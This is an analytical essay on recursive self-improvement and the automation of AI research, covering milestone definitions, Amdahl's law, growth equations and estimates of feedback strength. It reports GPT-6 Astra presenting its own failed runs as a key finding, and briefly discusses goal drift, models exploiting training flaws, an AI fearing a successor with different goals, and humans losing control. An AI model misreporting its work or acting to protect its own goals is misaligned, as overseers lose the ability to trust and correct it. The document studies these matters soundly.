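Lermen says the distinction matters because it affects the speed of "takeoff", the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He considers a fast takeoff very likely with direct self-modification, which has short feedback loops. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. Lermen expects each round of automated research to take longer, though he still thinks such research will speed up AI development substantially.

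The best historical counterexample is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Its rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb, including those that did the modifying. It became champion of a war game without ever having played a human. In *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered it more recursive in an important sense than humans or natural selection. But EURISKO eventually stopped making progress, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options.

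Neither access to one's own workings nor a short loop guarantees a fast takeoff. An agent that edits itself every hour and gains 0.1% each time would be almost 18 times as good after 120 days. But if each gain were only half the previous one, the agent would never get more than 0.2% better, and a laboratory that spent the same 120 days on one successor model with a 50% improvement would be far ahead. The narrow kind of self-improvement would be faster if its gains didn't shrink, but working on itself doesn't ensure that an agent's gains stay the same size.

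### Does the narrow kind keep its goals?

Lermen also claims that an AI that understands itself probably understands how it stores its preferences, and could take care to preserve them. An AI that trains a successor faces the same difficulty as people do with AI today in making sure that the new system shares its maker's goals. Goals could drift a little with each generation. A new model might also learn to exploit flaws in training tasks that a less capable predecessor designed.

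The LessWrong post that separates "easy" from "hard" recursive self-improvement also claims that the hard kind carries no danger of misaligned goals, because the AI rebuilds itself with its goals intact instead of training a successor. But this makes the hard kind safe by definition, and an actual attempt to rebuild a neural network might damage its goals along with everything else. One commenter also asked how a new version of oneself differs from a successor.

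The Gödel machine is a better test because its safeguard is explicit. It accepts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is good according to its current utility function, so it would give up its goal only if doing so served that goal. The proof protects the goal, so a machine that required the same proof before switching on a separate successor would protect its goal equally well. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code but selects for benchmark scores, which do not measure whether an agent's goals have changed.

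Which goals were preserved would also matter. Lermen expects both routes to end by default in humans losing control. The LessWrong post suggests one possible advantage of the easy kind. If an AI cares about its own survival, it would have reason to fear a successor with different goals and might help people slow things down.

### Two systems that improve each other

Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, pointed out that someone looking only for a system that edits itself could easily miss two systems that improve each other. In programming, a function is recursive if it calls itself, but two functions that call each other are also recursive together, even if neither calls itself. In the same way, one AI might improve another because it needs the other's help with a task, while the other improves the first for its own reasons. Both would keep getting better even though neither could modify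 itself.

AlphaEvolve and Gemini are a modest example, since each helps to improve the other. Each looks like a system that improves something else when examined alone. A rule against AI systems modifying *themselves* would not cover such a pair, and the mutual improvement would be even harder to notice if different companies owned the two systems.

### Improvement spread over many tools

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, extends this to thousands of parts. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he drops the word "self" and writes that recursive improvement is already happening through many specialised tools that people connect.

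One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for each type of network. Software such as Theano automated this, which allowed many more people to work in the field. Better methods for choosing training settings have often made the search at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination. He argues that removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain but removing all of them would be revolutionary, and that no single tool has to be generally intelligent for this to happen.

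His account fits a laboratory better than a lone machine rewriting itself. It is also broad enough to include Theano, which is not AI in any usual sense. The coding agents of 2026 have made the work less spread out, because one model can now do many of the jobs that used to need separate tools. Salvaggio points out that such agents are many instances of the same trained model, and argues that recursive gains need varied inputs. A hundred thousand automated researchers with the same weights may have the same blind spots, and in that respect they are closer to one "self" than to a research community.

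### Have people been doing this all along?

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had a still wider boundary in mind in the 1960s. In a passage quoted by Nielsen (2015), he described "augmenting human intellect" as increasing a person's ability to deal with complex problems. He meant a whole way of working that combines hunches and trial and error with good notation, methods and electronic aids. He also wanted a team to build tools that would help it build better tools. If the "self" is the team and its tools, that is a plan for recursive self-improvement without AI.

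Hanson asked why, in that case, Engelbart had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that a computer might give people a 10% advantage on some problems, but that a mouse doesn't design better mice. He added that things would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson doubted the 10% and asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should count as recursive. He argued that many innovations have widened the range of things people can deliberately improve, and that each has made further growth possible. Yet lasting changes in the growth rate have been very rare. If Hanson is right, new feedback loops are common in economic history, and the appearance of another is not in itself a reason to expect an explosion.

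Yudkowsky answered that farming and self-rewriting code differ, and that one has to admit this before arguing about whether they will behave alike. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they will behave differently. Hanson's objection does defeat the claim that feedback from tools to better tools is new, because such feedback is as old as toolmaking if the boundary of the "self" is drawn widely enough.

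Yudkowsky's division between improver and material still identifies something new, even without a single mind that edits itself. People improved their tools for centuries, but the ideas came from human brains, which the tools did not redesign. When a successor model takes over research from its predecessor, the source of the ideas is a product of the loop, even if the model does not understand how it works. In practice, people can teach what they know but cannot copy their ability, whereas a company can run a better model on all its machines at once. A new generation of researchers also takes about two decades to grow up, while a new generation of models takes months.

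A sensible choice of "self" is the smallest group that contains both what improves and most of what does the improving. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self is the agents, their unchanging model and the procedure that selects them. For Anthropic in 2026, it is the laboratory, because people still choose most of the goals and judge most of the results. If people stopped doing this, the self would shrink to the line of models.

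## Deciding how much human work may remain

People in an AI laboratory will probably not all stop choosing goals and judging results at once. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers of the leading companies think fully automated research is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of the tools researchers already had. Both views fit a laboratory in which AI does part of the work, because research can be automated to different degrees.

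*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks covering the work of a leading laboratory and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person still directs. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. It needs little or no human involvement only at 5. Anthropic's claim that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research corresponds to a 4. A laboratory could reach 4 on every task and still have a person approving each result.

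### What would happen if the people left

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the scale by asking how far output in a field would fall if every human in it stopped working. In farming, output would still fall by 100%. A combine harvester multiplies what a farmer can do, but with no people at all the machines would sit idle.

AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when removing the people would no longer stop progress entirely. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed progress up. AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A human with a chess program can draw against another program by playing every move their own program recommends, but then the human contributes nothing.

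For her own forecasts, Cotra uses a different test of "full automation": if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the number arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. A company could therefore pass this test even if its technical staff still sped up its progress somewhat.

In April 2026 she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because large teams of agents left to themselves would likely get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She also thought adequacy would pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely manage it.

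Cotra sets the same three milestones for AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, and expects AI to reach them only after supremacy in research.

### Milestones named after jobs

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, instead defines its thresholds by the jobs an AI can do. In the wording that Cunningham collected, a *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the job of the best human researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In December 2025 the group defined "faster" as 30 times the speed and "many" as 30 times the number of agents. It also required enough variety of expertise to replace other top researchers with different skills.

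Such definitions should include speed and cost because an AI might pass a test in a way no company could afford to use. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* therefore counts a task only if the AI completes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses another milestone for coding, the *automated coder*, which it describes as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. This is Cotra's parity applied to coding alone. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

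Forethought, a research institute, has set two different conditions for AI taking over a laboratory's whole research staff. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) requires AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies. "Remote" leaves out anyone who has to be on site, such as a technician installing servers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets a much harder condition, in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 systems doing the work of 900,000 people. Forethought uses the acronym ASARA for both conditions, although AI could meet the first while doing no more research than the people it replaced.

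When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered the model the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. Interns are junior and have supervisors, so the title is compatible with humans still doing a large share of the work.

None of these milestones comes with a ready-made test, but some observations would be convincing:

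| Milestone | An observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Agents work for many months without any human researcher or engineer, and the models they produce are better than the ones they started with. |
| Parity | Comparable teams lose more by giving up AI than by handing it all their work. |
| Cotra's "full automation" | A leading company's technical staff stay away, and progress slows by less than a quarter. |
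| Supremacy | Projects do better and cost less when people keep out of them. |
| Automated coder | A company that has to choose dismisses its software engineers and keeps the AI. |
| Superhuman coder | In a trial covering all of a company's coding, AI matches the best engineer on every kind of task in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI takes over from the best researchers in several specialities and produces work as good in a thirtieth of the time, with 30 copies for each of them. |
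| Replacement of remote research staff | A company fills every remote research post with AI, and its research does not slow down. |

Companies are unlikely to run the more drastic of these experiments. A short experiment would also be misleading, because agents could spend the first few weeks working through ideas that people had left behind.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

As long as people do some of the work, the pace of the whole depends heavily on the part that AI has not sped up. If a project used to take 100 days and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster, that part now takes 8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 days of work were done instantly, the project would still take 20 days and be only five times faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project would take ten days and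 be ten times faster.

If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes from speeding up the last few percent of the work. Making half of the work instantaneous only doubles the pace, while making 98% instantaneous speeds up the whole 50 times, and 99% speeds it up 100 times.

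The 28-day project also puts numbers on Cotra's milestones. If the AI disappeared, the project would take 100 days again, which is 28% of its present pace. If the people disappeared, everything would depend on how long the AI needed for the part that takes them 20 days:

| AI's time for the people's part | Project without people | Pace compared with 28 days | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
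| It never finishes | Never ends | 0% | None |
| 1,000 days | 1,008 days | 3% | Adequacy |
| 90 days | 98 days | 29% | Parity |
| 29 days | 37 days | 76% | Cotra's "full automation" |
| 19 days | 27 days | 104% | Supremacy |

AI reaches parity here while it is four and a half times slower than people at the work they still do. The real project takes 28 days in every row except the last, because people keep doing their part as long as they are faster at it. A company could therefore pass adequacy and parity without its pace changing at either point.

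### Weak links, and ways around them

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In the passage Cunningham quotes, Jones argues that automating intelligence raises the growth rate, but that "weak links", steps that the rest depend on and that nobody has managed to speed up, hold growth back. Jones thinks growth accelerates only when automation has removed the vast majority of these weak links.

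Human code review, the bottleneck at Anthropic, is a weak link of this kind. When the company tried its Claude reviewer on old code, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people still have to look for the other two thirds.

The usual reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas a company can reorganise its work around whatever has become easy to do. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising the main results, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways to communicate. If 6 of the 20 human days in the example were spent on memos and meetings of this kind, dropping them would cut the project to 22 days and raise the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.5. A team with enough computing power might also run ten experiments at once instead of spending a week deciding which one was best.

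There is probably quite a lot of room for this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that fairly simple improvements to scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work, will make AI significantly more useful. But a commenter thought that AI does well on very long tasks partly because they are easy to split up and delegate, and expected less from work that one couldn't hand to a huge team of people who knew little about the project. Much of the judgement in research is hard to delegate in this way, because deciding whether to continue a line of work usually requires knowing what else the group has tried.

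Reorganised work also makes savings hard to count. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic says that work of this kind wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it would be wrong to record this as four years saved.

Reorganisation therefore makes Amdahl's law a poor guide to exact numbers, but it does not remove weak links. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people could concentrate on setting directions, a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction settled at 8% and the rest took no time, the work would go 12.5 times faster, but this source of acceleration would then run out unless people's part kept shrinking.

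### What "80% of the code" measures

Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code, should not go straight into the formula, because it does not by itself show that people do only the remaining fifth of the work.

The figure is the share of lines entering Anthropic's production codebase that the company attributes to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share of lines, because the tracking misses some of Claude's contributions and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

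But Amdahl's law uses the share of *time* that a task took before AI sped it up. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code and now spent none, they would work about 1.4 times faster. Using 80% in the formula would give a fivefold speedup. Even a share of hours would be only a rough guide. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, one researcher cautioned that automation's overall impact might be much greater or smaller than the share of work hours suggests.

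People can write a smaller share of the lines without writing less code. If the eightfold rise in merged code took an Anthropic engineer from 100 lines a day to 800, a fifth of the new total would be 160 lines, more than the engineer wrote before. In practice, many of those 160 lines are probably not handwritten, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. The figure is good evidence that Claude has taken over the typing, but we can infer little from it about who decides what the code should do or who finds out whether it was worth writing.

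Anthropic has some evidence on those decisions too. At points where researchers had taken a wrong turn, its best model did better than they had 64% of the time. The company also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. How well a model would do over a normal week depends on how often researchers go wrong, which neither figure measures.

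### Giving agents a whole research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when nobody has broken the work into measurable pieces. It gave them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

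One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input no longer resembles its usual data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days with $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the open web.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Twelve collaborators had predicted the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

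The engineering went much better than most of the collaborators had expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and people had to step in for a technical fault only once, when there was a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents went wrong in how they used their results. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work instead of starting again. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called its reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

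The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. More money would probably not have helped, since both runs ended with over half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but failed in much the same ways.

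Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The low grades are still hard to dismiss, because the graders complained about basic problems such as hand-picked data. A better reason for caution is that stronger models have come out since. It is also unclear how much a laboratory's progress depends on this kind of research. Anthropic says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent that cannot write a NeurIPS paper might still do most of the work that produces a laboratory's progress.

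These models clearly could not have replaced any remote researcher at a leading company. It is harder to say whether they had reached adequacy, which requires only some progress. Both graders found minor results that interested them, but people had supplied the questions.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the AI also took over that step. Given one or two sentences naming a research area, a coding agent chose its own questions, did the research and wrote the papers, five of which are public. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions, and AI reviewers can be lenient. One of the outside review tools in the NeurIPS study had recommended accepting early drafts.

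In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Most research jobs also include much work that is less ambitious than inventing a new method, such as planning a pilot study or drawing a clear chart. Epoch AI tested models on work of this kind from its own staff's jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results by the criteria for human employees, and a score of 100% would mean a task was fine to automate (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate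 Epoch*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In November the group published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

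A score of 65% does not mean that AI does 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone has to spend time finding mistakes like that. If a task takes a person ten hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes six, then whatever the score, the work goes 1.7 times faster.

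Epoch is not an AI developer, so its tasks only roughly represent a leading laboratory's. Its average may also understate progress. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the test will always consist of work that still needs people, and the average could stay at 65% while the human share shrinks.

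## Deciding whether the improvement feeds on itself

Even if AI took over all the research at a laboratory, progress might speed up only once. The larger, faster workforce would produce better models sooner, but the pace could then level off or fall again. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must make the next one come sooner without more people or chips.

Forethought illustrates the difference with a toy model. A fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

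If the second halving instead takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the waits are 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

### An equation for growth in ideas

Most economic models of this process start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies:

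dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, and **dA/dt** is how fast it is rising.
- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) is how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work.
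- **β** (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve halves every time A doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as technology advances. Jones argued that growth had stayed steady because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

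AI changes the equation because it can supply the researchers itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does per unit of compute, and let C be the compute available to run it. The total amount of labour is then C × A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this in place of L:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If compute is fixed, only the last factor changes. Each time A doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with every doubling, and growth is super-exponential. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, the growth rate falls.

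Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. The table uses six months as the length of the first doubling and keeps compute fixed.

| λ − β | Change from one doubling to the next | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Takes 87% as long | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | Just under 3 years |
| 0 | Takes the same time | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
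| −0.2 | Takes 15% longer | 6.9 months | 21 months | About 10 years |

AI becomes about a thousand times as efficient in every row. Economists call the last row a "fizzle", but its growth only slows, and efficiency never levels off as Chalmers's shrinking series does. If the doublings in the first row never stopped, infinitely many would fit into less than four years, and A would reach infinity. This doesn't happen in reality, partly because of delays in the loop.

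The equation also shows what a one-off speed-up looks like. Suppose the laboratory in the last row buys enough compute to work four times as fast. Its next doubling takes a month and a half instead of six months, which would look like the start of an explosion. But the purchase changes only C, not λ or β, so each doubling still takes 15% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, or about two and a half years, a doubling takes six months again.

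### Two meanings of r

Many papers summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, *r*, but they define it differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the ratio λ/β, as Forethought does. Growth is super-exponential when r is above 1 in either sense, so it is easy to miss that the definitions differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 in the first sense and 1.5 in the second.

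The ratio λ/β, written r from here on, is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. It does not determine how quickly progress would accelerate. Values of 1.2 for λ and 0.8 for β also give a ratio of 1.5, but each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last instead of 87%.

### Three links in the loop

In Jones's equation, the number of AI researchers is the only thing that improves. In practice, models also become more capable, so Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three links. They measure each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

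1. **From research to algorithms.** They estimate this link by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
2. **From capabilities to research.** This is how much more research gets done when models improve. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. **From algorithms to capabilities.** They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points.

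The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of its three links exceeds 1. Algorithms that are 1% better must therefore lead to at least 1% more research. They raise a model's score by only 0.065 points, so each full point must bring about 15% more research. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise a laboratory's research productivity by about 15%.

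Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

Even 9% is probably too high. Staff tend to overestimate their own gains, and research also depends on compute, so making researchers more productive does not raise output in proportion. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight made them 3.3 times as productive, which is roughly 15% a point.

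The first link is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms improve tenfold each year, counting every stage of training. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the first link is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. With a lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%.

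The answer could also differ between parts of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only the processes that use half of the training compute, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration before such a limit a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, so models might improve rapidly at optimising code without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

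All of this assumes fixed compute, but better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. If the company's finances count as part of the loop, acceleration is easier to sustain because more of the inputs come from inside the loop. Anyone who says that AI progress is self-sustaining should therefore also say whether they include the compute bought with that revenue.

### A reproduction number

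*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the same threshold with a *reproduction number*, like the one used for epidemics. An epidemic grows if each infection causes more than one other. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is χa/σ, and small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if this number is above 1.

- **a** is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity.
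- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives review, testing and training, and reaches the next model.
- **σ** (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If we measure capability by the logarithm of A and ignore delays, Burtsev's equation becomes Jones's, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β. The reproduction number is then r. The advantage of Burtsev's equation is that it shows χ separately. This matters because a laboratory whose agents have excellent ideas can still have weak feedback if most of those ideas are waiting for review.

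Burtsev points out that fast progress is not evidence of self-amplification, because more money and staff can produce it while the reproduction number stays below 1. A number slightly above 1 may also look like ordinary progress at first. Feedback can matter a great deal even when it isn't self-sustaining. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number never reaches 1, yet AI far beyond human level arrives after 74 years instead of 96.

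In another scenario, *a* is 3, χ begins at 0.5 and σ at 2, so the reproduction number begins at 0.75. It rises slightly above 1 as more of the gains get through, then falls as progress gets harder. This brief amplification still helps bring human-level AI forward from 24 years away to 13. Burtsev chose these values for illustration and says that nobody has directly estimated the important ones, so the dates are not forecasts.

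The model also covers several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because each gain leads to further gains totaling 1.1 times its size. An audit of one laboratory could therefore correctly find no self-sustaining acceleration even though the industry as a whole had it.

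### The estimates so far

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software in some field has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, covers several kinds of software. Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli made the most recent estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), using the falling amount of compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, together with three estimates for training.

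| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer vision | – | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Solvers for logic problems | – | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
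| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals where the sources specify a level. Most of them include 1. The main exception within AI is the higher estimate for language models, but Tadepalli's estimate for the same field is much closer to 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest central estimate.

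The rows are also less independent than they look, since three concern computer vision. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses 1.25 for software, but that figure comes from the work of Erdil and colleagues, so it is not another measurement.

Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. It comes from dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of the number of researchers (about 2.4-fold), both as logarithms. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that this division probably overstates returns substantially in chess. If λ is 1, each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last at the low end of Tadepalli's range, and two-thirds as long at the high end.

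Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. Averaging the estimates for the three fields gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

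However, a λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that additional researchers get in each other's way. If we keep the same ratio but lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the larger uncertainty is whether r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true value of r could be lower or higher than estimated. Compute grew rapidly in the years behind the estimates, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers in a field by counting the people who published papers in it, which could bias the result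 either way.

### Efficiency is not enough

Tadepalli also objects to measuring the workforce only by its size. In Jones's equation, enough first-year students can replace any brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. He separates *efficiency*, how much work AI does per unit of compute, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

For the improvement to feed on itself, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the workforce doesn't grow. AI never has to take over every task, though, provided that the human share shrinks fast enough.

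To estimate how fast the work that still needs people is shrinking, Tadepalli used METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling would automate about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the required 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

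This step assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, so that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed days of engineering and still misjudged their results within hours. If judgement remains difficult even in short tasks, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli's calculation suggests.

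Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that this is not a 49% chance of an explosion, because the result depends on which ranges one considers plausible. The simulation is more useful for showing that we most need to know how fast efficiency improves. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

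### Would scarce compute stop it?

These estimates don't show whether a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could test all the ideas its AI researchers produced. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a useful experiment uses 1% of a laboratory's chips for a week, the laboratory can run 100 a week, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. More researchers would help only by choosing better experiments or making them smaller.

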